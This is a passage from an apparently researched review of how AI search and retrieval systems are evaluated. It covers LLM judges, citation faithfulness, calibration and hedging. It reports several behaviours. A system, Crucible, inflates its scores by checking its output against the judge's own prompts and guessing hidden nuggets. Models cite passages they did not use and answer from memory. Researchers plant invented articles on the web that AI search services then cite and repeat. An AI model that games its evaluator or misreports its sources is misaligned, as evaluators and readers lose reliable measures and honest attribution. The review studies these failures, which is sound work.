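With both, Crucible scored between 0.97 and 0.99 on all four measures, including nugget coverage and citation support. Some of these gains may be real, since deleting a bad citation also helps readers. The researchers compared two reports themselves, but only on one topic, which is far too few to settle the matter. They could not agree on which report had more relevant facts, although one researcher found the citations in the filtered report more faithful.

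Even without a leak, a system can guess some nuggets. For a request about lawsuits over the weedkiller Roundup, Crucible correctly guessed that the list would include a question about how much a court had ordered Roundup's maker, Bayer, to pay one plaintiff. Its sentence about how many cases Bayer had lost also happened to answer another question on the list, about what the lawsuits alleged. Guessing is presumably easier when a language model drafts the list, as in TREC's RAG track.

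The researchers also submitted versions of their system to TREC in 2025. In the RAGTIME track, checking the citations with the judge's prompts raised an automatic citation-support score from 0.83 to 0.99. In the RAG track, where people judged the citations, scores for different versions ranged from 0.59 to 0.80. *Insider Knowledge* presents this contrast as evidence that the method exploits a weakness in the judge.

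The contrast is suggestive, but the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. The tracks used different requests and documents, and RAGTIME, unlike the RAG track, gives no credit for partial support. Human assessors also make mistakes and disagree, so even excellent citations might not score 0.99 with them. A better test would have people judge the same RAGTIME reports before and after filtering. If the human score rose as much as the automatic one, the improvement would be real.

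The gain in citation precision for the Irankhah team's 2026 system also came from an automatic check, so part of the gain may be circular.

### Safeguards

*Insider Knowledge* recommends hiding the nuggets, using several prompts, and withholding some judge models from developers. Researchers can also submit systems to a platform that runs the evaluation without revealing its contents, as in TREC's Auto-Judge track. These measures make direct copying harder. But Clarke and Dietz argue that developers can approximate a secret prompt well enough to exploit it, and a withheld judge offers little protection if it makes the same errors as the models inside the systems.

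TREC's assessors traditionally worked from a description and narrative of the information need as well as a short query, but LLM judges often get only the query. Keller and colleagues had models write the missing descriptions and narratives. On the 2019 Deep Learning queries, this reduced the share of passages that LLM judges labeled relevant from 71% to 60%, closer to the 44% that human assessors labeled relevant.

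The benefit depended on what the model was given. When gpt-oss-120b wrote the description from the query alone, its kappa with the human labels fell from 0.41 to 0.37. When it also saw one relevant and one irrelevant passage, kappa rose to 0.46. On an older collection that already had descriptions written by people, its own versions gave a kappa of at most 0.44, compared with 0.56 for the originals. A model's description can therefore help when none exists, but it is a poor replacement for one written by the person who wants the information.

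**Classifiers for single topics.** For each topic, Gienapp, Potthast and colleagues (2025), in *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs*, trained a separate copy of a small ranking model on one assessor's judgments. Each classifier then labels documents the assessor never saw. This is close to the exception Soboroff allows, because the classifier is trained on the assessor's judgments, which the tested systems lack.

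The trained classifiers' agreement with human labels was between 0.81 and 0.88, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.32 to 0.58 for general models with a prompt. This comparison may overstate the classifiers' advantage, because it uses the complete set of labels, which seems to include some they were trained on. They also did well on judgments from an older collection that were held back from training. Their advantage at ranking systems was smaller, and not always statistically significant for the top ten results.

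Gienapp and colleagues recommend 100 to 200 human judgments per topic, and warn that using a classifier inside a search system would amount to training on the test. Their method is designed for documents, so judging written answers would require a classifier that can recognise the same facts in new wording and check them against the cited pages.

*Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Dietz, 2026) describes a tool that has people decide which "nuggets" of information a good answer should contain before they see any suggestion from a model. An expert reads anonymous answers in random order, highlights important passages and writes notes. A model turns each note into a question and shows which answers it would match, and the expert can then revise the question. The model then looks for the final nuggets in all the answers.

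This order is meant to stop people from simply approving a model's suggestions. It also avoids asking a tired expert to give one overall mark to a long answer. Experts can mark a nugget as something to avoid, so an evaluator could penalise an error that ordinary nugget scores ignore, such as the wrong date for the ascent of Everest. But the tool is a prototype, and Dietz does not measure whether it produces better evaluations. Crucible's results also show that nuggets written entirely by people still need to stay secret.

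### Ranking ordinary systems, ranking the best ones, and stating a rate

The evidence supports using LLM judges to rank a broad range of ordinary systems over a few dozen queries or more, provided the systems don't use the judge's signals. It is strongest for judging retrieved documents, since TREC's human and automatic rankings agreed less closely on citation support.

The evidence does not support relying on an LLM judge alone to choose among the best systems. For the top 20 systems in the 2024 track, the tau between the LLM judge's ranking and the human ranking was only 0.51, and leading systems are the most likely to contain models like the judge. A more capable judge might agree with people better, but developers could use the same model in their systems. Evaluators therefore need people to judge at least the leading systems, with enough queries to tell them apart.

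There is even less reason to state an absolute rate, because the rate can change with the prompt. In the tests by Alaofi and colleagues, people judged 33% of passages relevant. GPT-4o judged 32% relevant with the basic prompt, but 41% with one that asked how useful the passage would be for writing a report. People had rejected about three in ten of the passages that made up the 32%, and the total was close to the human one only because GPT-4o also rejected a similar number that people had judged relevant.

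Human judgments of a random sample of claims can correct a support rate measured by an LLM judge. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of a system's claims as supported. People check random samples of the accepted and rejected claims and find support for 85% of the accepted ones and 20% of the rejected ones. The corrected rate is 0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.20, or 78.5%. This rate still depends on how strict those people are, and small samples leave a wide margin of error. Evaluators also need new samples for each system, because a system that rewrites its sentences until the judge accepts them may have many more errors among its accepted claims.

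## Experiments that alter the sources

A support check cannot show whether a model took a fact from the cited page or remembered it, but changing the page can help. If a system cites a mountaineering society's page for the date of the first ascent of Everest, an evaluator who controls the page can change 1953 to 1951 and ask again. If the new answer still gives 1953, that date didn't come from the page, and the date in the first answer may not have either.

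Wallat and colleagues consider a citation faithful only if the cited document influenced the statement. They derive two predictions from this condition. Altering the relevant facts in the document should change the statement or make the model rely on other evidence or its memory. Adding irrelevant text to the prompt should leave the citation where it was, provided the answer stays the same. Researchers have tested both predictions.

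### Copying a few words into another passage

Wallat and colleagues tested the second prediction on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere built for retrieval-augmented generation. They gave it 1,444 real user questions from the Natural Questions dataset, each with five short Wikipedia passages. Command R+ marks the exact words that each citation covers, usually a short phrase such as "Emperor penguin". The researchers copied that phrase to the end of a different passage and asked the question again.

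A phrase that contains no facts gives the model no good reason to cite a passage. Wallat and colleagues therefore took a new citation to the altered passage as a sign of post-rationalization, in which the model reaches its answer first and then finds matching text to cite.

| Passage that received the copied words | How often the model cited it |
|---|---|
| A random passage | 12% (116 of 936) |
| A passage the model had judged relevant but not cited | 57% |
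| A passage the model had cited for something else | 55% |

The commonly quoted figure, that up to 57% of citations are post-rationalized, is the highest result from three artificial conditions, so it doesn't estimate the share of unfaithful citations in ordinary answers. The percentages also seem to cover only the 63% to 70% of cases in which the copied words reappeared in the new answer. Command R+ can attach several citations to the same words, so some of the new citations may have been added alongside the original instead of replacing it.

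### Subtracting what would have happened anyway

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. The model had to end every sentence with exactly one citation, so any new citation had to replace the old one. In one case, it correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the article about Ledger was still in the prompt.

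They also added a control that the original test lacked, which is the same prompt without the copied words. The effect of copying is the share of cases that cite the passage with the words, minus the share that cite it without them. These are the results on Natural Questions:

| Passage altered | What counts as a citation | With copied words | Without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved but not cited | On the matching sentence | 52/371 (14.0%) | 0/371 (0%) | +14.0 points |
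| Taken from another question | On the matching sentence | 40/371 (10.8%) | 0/371 (0%) | +10.8 points |
| Already cited for another sentence | Anywhere in the answer | 58/69 (84.1%) | 69/69 (100%) | −15.9 points |
| Already cited for another sentence | On the matching sentence | 9/69 (13.0%) | 0/69 (0%) | +13.0 points |

The researchers selected the passages in the third row because the original answer already cited them. The model cited all of them without the copied words, so the 84% in that row means that copying made a citation less likely. The equivalent figures on the four datasets ranged from 79% to 90%. Only the last row, where the citation has to be on the sentence that the words came from, shows an effect of post-rationalization.

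The experiment's design guarantees the zero in the first row. Removing the four words restores the original prompt, the model always gave the same answer to the same prompt in this set-up, and the researchers had picked a passage that this answer didn't cite. The subtraction therefore can't separate the effect of these particular words from the effect of adding any words. A stricter control would add four unrelated words to the same passage. If that moved 4% of the citations, matching words would account for only 10 of the 14 points.

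Search products often answer the same question differently each time, so tests of them would need a measured control too. An evaluator would have to run the unaltered version repeatedly to measure how often the citation changes without any alteration.

The rate also depended on the questions. For the same model, it was 9.1% and 14.8% on two other question sets based on Wikipedia, but 2.9% on a set based on other web pages.

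Khan and Bhuyan then tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. On Natural Questions, the agents' rates were 12.8%, 14.1% and 14.7%, against 14.0% for the original model. The difference between Search-R1, which had the lowest rate, and the original model was −1.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −6.9 to 4.2. No agent was significantly better than the original model on any of the four datasets, and one, R-Search, was significantly worse on the web pages, by 3.0 points.

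This makes sense, because the reward didn't depend on the citations. However, the study could have missed an improvement smaller than about seven points, and a seven-point improvement would halve the rate on Natural Questions. The agents also had to work from five fixed passages, although they were trained to run their own searches.

### What a moved citation proves

When a citation moves, a few matching words have changed which passage the model cites, but this is weaker evidence about where the answer came from. The model may have read about the Joker in the article on Ledger and then chosen its citation by matching words, which happened to lead to the right article the first time. In that case, the first citation was faithful even though it later moved. A model could also answer from memory and then pick the passage that best supports the answer. Its citations would be unfaithful but would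 stay in place and pass the test. The 14% is therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for the share of unfaithful citations.

Khan and Bhuyan raise another objection to their own test. The altered passage contains words from the claim, so a model that cites it may just be following the instruction to answer from the passages. The copied words "Heath Ledger plays the" don't support anything about the Joker, but a reader might accept "Tenzing on 29 May 1953" as weak support for the date. Nobody has checked by hand how often the copied words give this kind of support.

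*How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) supports the idea that citing and answering can be partly separate. Van Dort and Heuss gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct simple questions, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied internal values from one run into the other to find which ones made the model add a citation.

The decision depended heavily on whether the same name, such as "Uganda", appeared in both the question and the document. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the most decisive factors. Strengthening the parts of the model that favoured citing restored more than 90% of missing citations and barely changed the answers. This evidence comes from one small model and mostly from questions with a single document, but it offers a plausible explanation for why copied words can move a citation.

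It is unclear how far results from a 7-billion-parameter model apply to search products, which probably use much larger ones. Command R+ is more than ten times as large and cited the altered passages more often, but it also used a different citation format, so size may not be the reason. Researchers could run the test on many commercial models, because they would only need to supply the passages and read the answers.

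### Changing a fact in the passages

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested the first prediction, that altering the relevant facts should alter the answer. They found a number, usually a date, that appeared in both the answer and the retrieved passages. They replaced it throughout the passages with a false one and asked again. If the passages about Everest now give 1951, the new answer falls into one of these groups:

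| New answer | Classification |
|---|---|
| "29 May 1951" | From the passages |
| "29 May 1953" | From memory |
| "29 May 1951, but this may be an error, since the climb was in 1953" | From the passages, with an objection |
| "In the early 1950s" | Left out |

Among five Qwen2.5 models, the share of answers from memory rose from 1.2% for the smallest (0.5 billion parameters) to 13.3% for the largest (14 billion). Larger models may rely on memory more because they remember more. But size is not the only factor, since the share was 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B, which is smaller than the largest Qwen2.5 model.

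In the four models with more than 1.5 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of the answers from memory still had a citation. For example, after the researchers changed the passages about the Seljuk Empire to give the date 1866, a model answered that the empire began in 1037 and cited two of those passages.

Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory more often when the false date was further from the true one. The rate was 4.6% when the dates were 2 to 5 years apart, 8.2% at 18 to 40 years, and 16.3% at 120 to 200 years. A model that rejects a date that is wrong by two centuries may be using good judgement, so Abbas and colleagues suggest that the test measures resistance to contradictory evidence. A model might also have taken the date from the original passage and fallen back on memory only when the altered passage looked wrong.

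An early version of the experiment left the passages' titles unchanged, so the true date was sometimes still visible. Correcting this cut the rate from 12.4% to 6.5% for Qwen2.5-1.5B, from 18.7% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama. The order of the three models did not change, so the ranking was more stable than the rates, as with human relevance judgments.

Abbas and colleagues also found that automatic support checks were no better than chance at identifying answers that came from memory. They argue that this happens because a model answering from memory chooses a passage that agrees with its answer. This explanation works well for ordinary pages but doesn't fit this experiment, where the altered passages no longer contained the remembered date. Comparing the dates would have revealed the mismatch, so the small checking models they used seem to have missed it.

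Knowing a fact is also poor evidence that a model ignored its sources. In 220 cases, Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original value without any passages, but it followed the altered passages in 191 of those cases. Abbas and colleagues built a detector that compares a model's probabilities for the value with and without the passages. It mostly detected what the model knew, and more than half of its warnings would have been false.

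### When the source is wrong

When Abbas and colleagues changed the first iPhone's release date to 1967 in the source passages, Qwen2.5-7B answered that the phone came out on 29 June 1967 and cited those passages. The answer is wrong but faithful to its source. If the model had cited the same passages for the correct year, 2007, it would have been unfaithful to them.

Two benchmarks from 2024 grade this situation in opposite ways. *ClashEval* compares a model's answer from memory with its answer after reading a passage, when only one of the two is correct. It counts following a false passage as an error.

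| Model | Followed the passage when it was wrong | Followed the passage when it was right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 49.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 90.3% |

Claude Opus and GPT-4o accepted correct passages about equally often, but GPT-4o followed false ones nearly twice as often as Claude Opus. An evaluation needs to include both correct and false passages. If it used only false ones, a model could score perfectly by ignoring everything it read. Such a model would be useless in a search system, which has to report events more recent than the model's training.

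FaithEval, the other 2024 benchmark, counts following a false passage as a success. *aiXamine* (2025) describes it as 4,992 pairs of questions and contexts. The expected response is "unknown" if the context lacks the answer and "conflict" if it contains conflicting answers. If the context contradicts common knowledge, the model should give the false answer in the context. *HalluLens* (2025) reports that models often failed in this last case because they fell back on common knowledge.

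A model that corrects a false statement in its source therefore does well on ClashEval and badly on FaithEval. FaithEval's standard suits someone who asks for a summary of a contract and wants its actual terms, however strange, while ClashEval's suits someone who looks up a date and wants the true one. Evaluators need to tell the model whether to report what the source says or give the true answer, or the score will partly reflect how the model interprets the request.

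Newer studies have found that conflicts between memory and sources still affect recent models. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites a study in which GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% on tasks that call for the model's own knowledge, but 33.7% when the prompt contained plausible conflicting text. It also tries to explain why earlier studies disagreed. In one, models kept their remembered answer 47% of the time after researchers swapped a name in a passage. In another, models followed a fluent passage arguing for the false answer 96% of the time. *Three Regimes* attributes the difference to the quality of the false evidence, which fits the finding that models accept small changes to a date more readily than large ones.

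Memory can also interfere when a model only has to reason from a document. *MemoReason* (2026) replaced people, places and other entities in documents with fictitious ones. The accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.5-27B fell as the share of entities replaced rose towards half, then partly recovered as it approached 100%. Documents about entirely unfamiliar entities seem to be easier than documents that give familiar entities unfamiliar relationships, because only the latter contradict what the model remembers. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) instead removed the key evidence and checked whether the model stopped answering.

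For a search system, the best response to a conflict is often to report it, as Qwen2.5-14B sometimes did. Asked when the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, it gave the altered date of 2029, cited the passages and warned that the dates looked too high. Abbas and colleagues found such warnings, which also gave the value the model remembered, in about a quarter of Qwen2.5-14B's cases, but in fewer than 1% for each of the other models they tested.

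Their scoring counts these answers as coming from the passages. Excluding them raises the model's rate of answering from memory from 13.3% to 20.0%. Human annotators often classified them as coming from memory, so people disagree about which of the two original categories fits. A separate category would be more informative, because an answer that reports the conflict lets the reader decide whether to trust the source.

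### An invented concept on the live web

In laboratory tests, researchers choose the passages that the model reads. To test a public search product in the same way, they must put a new page on the web and wait for the product to find it. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment that Southern reported in October 2026. The researchers had published the pages in April.

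The researchers first asked ten AI search services 120 questions and recorded which websites the services cited. For each service, they then chose the highest-ranked site where they could publish. This gave them nine sites, including Medium, YouTube and the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu. They posted 27 articles, one on each site for each of three topics: an invented concept, an opinion on an existing subject, and an invented product. Each article contained "markers", distinctive phrases or numbers that they could look for in later answers.

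The invented concept had not appeared on the web before, so a marker in an answer was very unlikely to have come from the model's training. This avoids the main ambiguity in the laboratory tests. Within seven days, eight of the ten services had cited an article about the concept. Southern's figure of four covers only the English-language services. The table gives their results and those of Doubao, a Chinese service.

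| Service | Answers citing an article | Answers repeating a marker |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 94% | 53% |
| Doubao | 86% | 66% |
| Google AI | 45% | 6% |
| Perplexity | 37% | 0% |
| ChatGPT | 35% | 10% |

These percentages only count answers from the day a service first cited an article, which guarantees at least one success and leaves out the services that never cited one. Across the eight services counted, the citation rate was 62.9%, or 129 of 205 answers. With all ten services and all seven days included, it would be about 37%, or 129 of roughly 350.

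Perplexity cited the articles but never repeated a marker. A repeated marker would have been good evidence that an answer drew on an article. The cited articles may have had little effect on its answers, or it may have used parts of them that contained no marker.

The opinion and the invented product each received citations from only three services. But Liu and colleagues tried ten more invented topics, from food to entertainment, and nine produced at least one citation or marker. Existing coverage may be the main obstacle to getting the opinion cited, though the topics also differed in other ways.

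No true page about the concept existed, so the experiment doesn't measure how often a search service selects a false page over a true one. The articles were also more polished than a casual post, with subheadings, questions and answers, and at least three signs of authority, such as statistics or quotations. In all five paired tests, the article on a frequently cited site appeared in answers first. Among the less-cited sites, the most successful needed 20 articles before one appeared in any service's answers, and 40 articles on the researchers' own WordPress site were not cited within a week.

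Search Engine Journal's *AI Search Visibility for Local Business* describes an informal precedent that used one article. A BBC journalist published a made-up ranking of technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, with himself in first place. Within 24 hours, Google's AI Overviews, Gemini and ChatGPT had repeated it, but Claude had not. The article was on a personal site with little traffic, so a false claim apparently does not always have to appear on a frequently cited site to be repeated. One unusual query is too little evidence to rank the services.

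Liu and colleagues deleted their articles after 11 days. The number of citations fell, but Doubao was still citing the articles about the invented concept four days later, on the last day of testing. An evaluator who opened those links then would have found the pages gone, although they were online when Doubao first cited them.

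## Experiments on stated confidence and readers' trust

Readers can't test a search answer by changing its sources and asking again, as researchers can, so they have to judge it largely by how certain it sounds and what it cites. Both signals are often unreliable, because models tend to sound more certain than their accuracy justifies, and citations can raise readers' trust even when the links are bad.

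### Two measures of calibration

Expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts answers into bands by stated confidence, usually ten bands of equal width. It then compares the average confidence in each band with the share of answers that were right:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |share right in band b − average confidence in band b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in band b and N is the total number of answers. The Brier score is the average of (p − y)² over all answers, without grouping them into bands. In this formula, p is the stated confidence, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better for both measures.

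Suppose three systems answer ten questions each and all get six right.

| System | Stated confidence | Right answers | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 90% on five, 60% on five | 3 of 5, 3 of 5 | 0.15 | 0.285 |
| Birch | 60% on all ten | 6 of 10 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Cedar | 80% on five, 40% on five | 4 of 5, 2 of 5 | 0 | 0.20 |

Ash was right on 60% of the answers it gave with 90% confidence. These were half of its answers, so the 0.30 gap between confidence and accuracy gives it an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.15. In the Brier score, each wrong answer at 90% confidence adds 0.81 to the total, and each right one adds 0.01.

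Birch and Cedar both have a perfect ECE, but only Cedar's confidence helps a reader decide which answers to check. The answers Cedar gives with 80% confidence are right twice as often as those it gives with 40% confidence. The Brier score reflects this difference between the systems and ECE does not, so reporting both is useful.

### Stated confidence when a model can search

Search makes answers more accurate but may make stated confidence less reliable. In *Look It Up*, Kale (2025) asked four models 783 questions about facts that predate their training cutoffs, once without web search and once with it. Each model stated its confidence on a scale from 0 to 1 and could search at most twice. The figures below come from a later version of the paper, with tests from August 2026.

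| Model | Accuracy, search off | Accuracy, search on | ECE, search off | ECE, search on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 52.3% | 84.6% | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.4% | 74.7% | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5 | 75.5% | 90.7% | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1% | 86.8% | 0.08 | 0.21 |

Kale attributes the higher calibration errors to overconfidence, but that alone can't produce them. A purely overconfident model's expected calibration error (ECE) can't exceed its error rate, a limit it reaches by claiming 100% confidence in every answer. With search on, GPT-5-mini got 15.4% of the questions wrong, yet its ECE was 0.27. Either it was also badly underconfident about many right answers, or the accuracy and calibration figures cover different sets of answers.

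The paper also gives conflicting figures for GPT-5's accuracy without search. Kale reports 75.5%, but his counts of how often the model was right before and after searching imply at most 47%. The paper is therefore weak evidence about how much search harms calibration.

A higher number of searches may itself be a useful warning that an answer is wrong. GPT-5-mini was right on 94% of the questions it answered without searching, 86% of those it answered after one search and 65% of those it answered after two. Kale suggests that unnecessary searches can hurt accuracy. But a model presumably searches again when a question is hard or the first results were poor, so the second search may not be causing the errors.

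### Search tools and code tools

Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, asked whether all tools or only some make models overconfident. They compared web search with a code interpreter, which runs a program and returns its output. They tested Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, in three set-ups: without a tool, with instructions to use one, and after training to use one. The table gives the model's average confidence on questions it got wrong in all three set-ups.

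| Questions | Tool | No tool | Instructed to use it | Trained to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 87.9% | 90.1% | 94.8% |
| HotpotQA | Search | 85.9% | 91.1% | 96.7% |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | Code | 96.8% | 91.5% | 86.8% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | Code | 97.1% | 91.3% | 89.0% |

They attribute this to the different feedback the two tools give. A faulty program often produces an error message, but a search nearly always returns something, even if the results are irrelevant or false, and the model may be confident simply because it searched. This fits Kale's analysis of wrong answers after a search, most of which followed a badly worded query or poor sources. At most 17% occurred because the model mishandled good evidence. If the model fails to detect that its query was bad, there is little to lower its confidence.

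The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the tool's effect, because the search questions were general knowledge and the code questions were mathematics. The model began the mathematics questions at about 97% confidence, so its confidence could rise very little. Instructions to use code also cut its accuracy on MATH-500 from 63.4% to 48.6%, so some of its lost confidence may reflect failed attempts. Most of the overconfidence was present before any search. The model was already about 87% sure of its wrong answers to the general-knowledge questions, and search added 7 to 11 points.

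A later test in the same paper shows how much ECE depends on conditions outside the model. A search agent built on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model answered the SimpleQA Verified questions using a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and then using live web results. Its accuracy rose from 34.8% to 76.2%, and its ECE fell from 0.610 to 0.213. If it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 96% with Wikipedia and 97% with the web. Its confidence seems to have barely changed with the better source, and its ECE improved because more of its answers were right.

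Xuan and colleagues then tried to train such agents to be better calibrated. One natural reward gives a point for a right answer and subtracts the squared error in the stated confidence. Under that rule, an answer given with 0% confidence earns nothing whether it is right or wrong, so a model can do tolerably well by giving bad answers with low confidence. This happened with the 3-billion-parameter agent, whose ECE on SimpleQA Verified fell to 0.027 while its accuracy fell to 21.2%.

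Their alternative keeps the two cases apart. With stated confidence q and positive constants β₁ and β₂, the reward is:

- 1 + β₁ × (1 − (1 − q)²) for a right answer
- −β₂ × q² for a wrong answer

A right answer now always scores at least 1, and a wrong one scores at most 0. Expected calibration error fell to 0.192, and accuracy rose slightly to 36.6%. Calibration on search questions is therefore at least partly trainable, though Xuan and colleagues tested only models with 3 to 7 billion parameters on questions with short answers.

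### Confidence on BrowseComp

OpenAI's BrowseComp is a severe test of confidence because its answers are hard to find and even capable agents fail often. In *BrowseConf*, Ou, Li and colleagues (2025) had two open models, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-V3.1, end each answer with a confidence score from 0 to 100. For each model, at most 53% of the answers scored from 90 to 94 were right, and almost none of those scored below 70 were.

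The confidence scores were far too high, but they were still useful for ranking answers. Answers with confidence above 95% were right more than twice as often as average. Ou and colleagues therefore had the agent start again whenever its confidence fell below a threshold they had set on separate questions, up to ten attempts in all. This raised gpt-oss-120b's accuracy from 33.8% to 52.1% with an average of 3.8 attempts. Taking the most common answer from ten attempts gave 47.5%.

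As with relevance judgments, confidence scores can rank answers usefully even when the absolute numbers are wrong. A developer can use a score of 92 to decide whether to retry, but a reader who takes it to mean a 92% chance of being right will be misled. The ranking isn't always good either. On Natural Questions, the 3-billion-parameter search agent in Xuan and colleagues' study gave a randomly chosen right answer higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

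The prompt in *BrowseConf* also told the models to assume that every question had an answer and never to reply that they couldn't find one. They could express doubt only by giving a low score, and they might have declined many of those questions if allowed to.

### Hedges and the model's own uncertainty

Most search answers contain no percentages, so readers infer certainty from words such as "probably". Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, proposed a way to check whether this wording matches the model's own uncertainty.

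A second model reads each assertion and estimates how likely a reader would think it is, going only by the wording. This is its decisiveness, from 0 to 1. The researchers then ask the original model the same question 20 more times. Its confidence is the share of those answers that don't contradict the first. The score for an answer is

1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence|

over its assertions. Suppose a model writes that the ascent of Everest was "probably" on 29 May 1953, which a reader takes as a 70% chance, and 15 of the 20 repeats agree. The score is 1 − |0.70 − 0.75|, or 0.95. Without "probably", decisiveness would be 1 and the score would drop to 0.75.

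To compare models, the researchers average the scores at each level of confidence and give every level equal weight. A model that always sounds certain then gets 0.5, however often it really is certain. With an ordinary prompt, the five GPT and Gemini models scored between 0.52 and 0.57 because they didn't hedge at all. Instructions to hedge when unsure raised the best score to 0.70, which Gemini Ultra achieved.

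The scale is a misleading measure of progress because a model can score higher by hedging more, even if it doesn't hedge in the right places. A model that made every answer sound 50% likely would be off by 0.25 on average and score 0.75, higher than any model in the study. The correlation between decisiveness and confidence is more informative, and it was weak even in the best cases. Models hedged some answers that they gave consistently and flatly stated others that they kept changing.

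In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on 16 models and ten datasets. Average scores ran from 0.36 to 0.54 without special instructions and from 0.50 to 0.62 with the best of several simple prompts. For 14 of the 16 models, the correlation between average decisiveness and average confidence was below 0.25.

The scores also depend on the judge. On short answers with added hedges, the judge in *MetaFaith* had a correlation of 0.67 with people's ratings of how decisive the hedges were. For the earlier scoring method from Yona and colleagues, the correlation was only 0.21 on the same answers, although the method had seemed to agree well with people in their own, smaller check.

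More elaborate instructions help. Liu and colleagues report improvements of up to 61% with a method, also called *MetaFaith*, for writing prompts that get a model to reflect on its certainty before it answers. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) instead trained models on their own answers, with hedges added to reflect how much those answers varied. They aimed to change the models' wording without changing their answers.

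Methods that improve calibration against the truth don't necessarily improve hedging. One such method, which has a model list facts and reflect on them before stating its confidence, lowered GPT-4o-mini's hedging score on one dataset from 0.57 to 0.21. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) notes that most evaluations still examine hedging, stated confidence or abstention separately.

### Three things a hedge can match

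Asking a model the same question repeatedly measures how consistent its answers are, which is a poor guide to the quality of its evidence. A search system that finds the same travel blog every time may give the same wrong date every time. Under the standard of Yona and colleagues, it should then state that date without hedging.

A hedge in a search answer can reflect the model's uncertainty, the strength of the evidence, or disagreement among the sources. The next table shows how these three differ for the date of the ascent of Everest.

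| Pages retrieved | Repeats with the same date | Wording that fits the model's uncertainty | Wording that fits the pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel blog only | 20 of 20 | "On 2 June 1953" | "On 2 June 1953, according to a travel blog" |
| Mountaineering society only | 12 of 20 | "Possibly on 29 May 1953" | "On 29 May 1953" |
| Both | 20 of 20 | "On 29 May 1953" | "On 29 May 1953, though a travel blog has 2 June" |

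Disagreement between sources is also different from weak evidence. If two careful surveys give different heights for Everest, the best answer reports both. Giving one height with "probably" would hide that there are two good sources, and a reader couldn't tell whether the doubt came from the surveys or from the model.

A search system's answer should usually be as confident as the pages it cites, because a reader can check those pages. Tests of whether an answer keeps its source's "may" apply this standard to one source at a time. The model's own uncertainty still matters, because an answer that changes between runs may be unreliable even when each version cites a good page. An evaluator has to decide which standard applies before marking a hedge right or wrong.

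### Whether LLM judges mark hedged answers down

A model that learns to hedge well may lose marks for it. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) added phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", which didn't change the facts, to 2,000 answers that people had already marked right or wrong. LLM judges then marked each answer against a key.

These are the shares of correct answers that two of the judges accepted:

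| Judge | Source of the answers | No hedge | With a hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | GPT-4 | 95.0% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | New Bing | 92.4% | 66.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | GPT-4 | 94.8% | 91.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | New Bing | 94.6% | 93.1% |

The smaller judge rejected about half of GPT-4's correct answers once they contained a hedge. It also rejected 87.2% of GPT-4's wrong answers, up from 46.8%, because it was rejecting hedged answers whether or not they were correct. Hedges affected the larger judge much less, and human judges ignored them and went by the facts. Phrases that expressed certainty also lowered the judges' marks, but by less than hedges did.

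Comparing two answers side by side seems riskier. When researchers added hedges to a stronger model's answers, LLM judges switched their preference to a weaker model in more than 30% of cases. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) found a similar bias outside search. LLMs that scored job interviews gave hedged answers an average of 2.61 and confident ones 3.28.

The difference between the two Llama models suggests that newer judges may be less easily swayed. Evaluators can easily repeat the test by adding an unjustified hedge to answers with known marks and counting how many marks change. An evaluator who skips this test could accidentally penalise hedging, in addition to deliberately using right-or-wrong grading, which already rewards guessing.

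### When the retrieved pages lack the answer

Sometimes a system should abstain rather than hedge. *Sufficient Context* (Joren et al., 2024) separated questions whose retrieved passages contained enough information for an answer from those whose passages did not. Large models of the time did well on the first group, but on the second they often gave a wrong answer instead of declining.

Kale's paper includes a harder set of 288 questions whose answers had changed since the models were trained, such as who currently leads a company. A model could get these right only by searching. The four models didn't search on 6% to 12.5% of the questions, and they got all of those wrong. Their accuracy across the full set was only 61% to 71%. But the marking required a match with the answer key, so "I couldn't find a current source" counted as wrong, just as the name of a former chief executive did. The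 error rate therefore can't show how often the models answered when they should have abstained.

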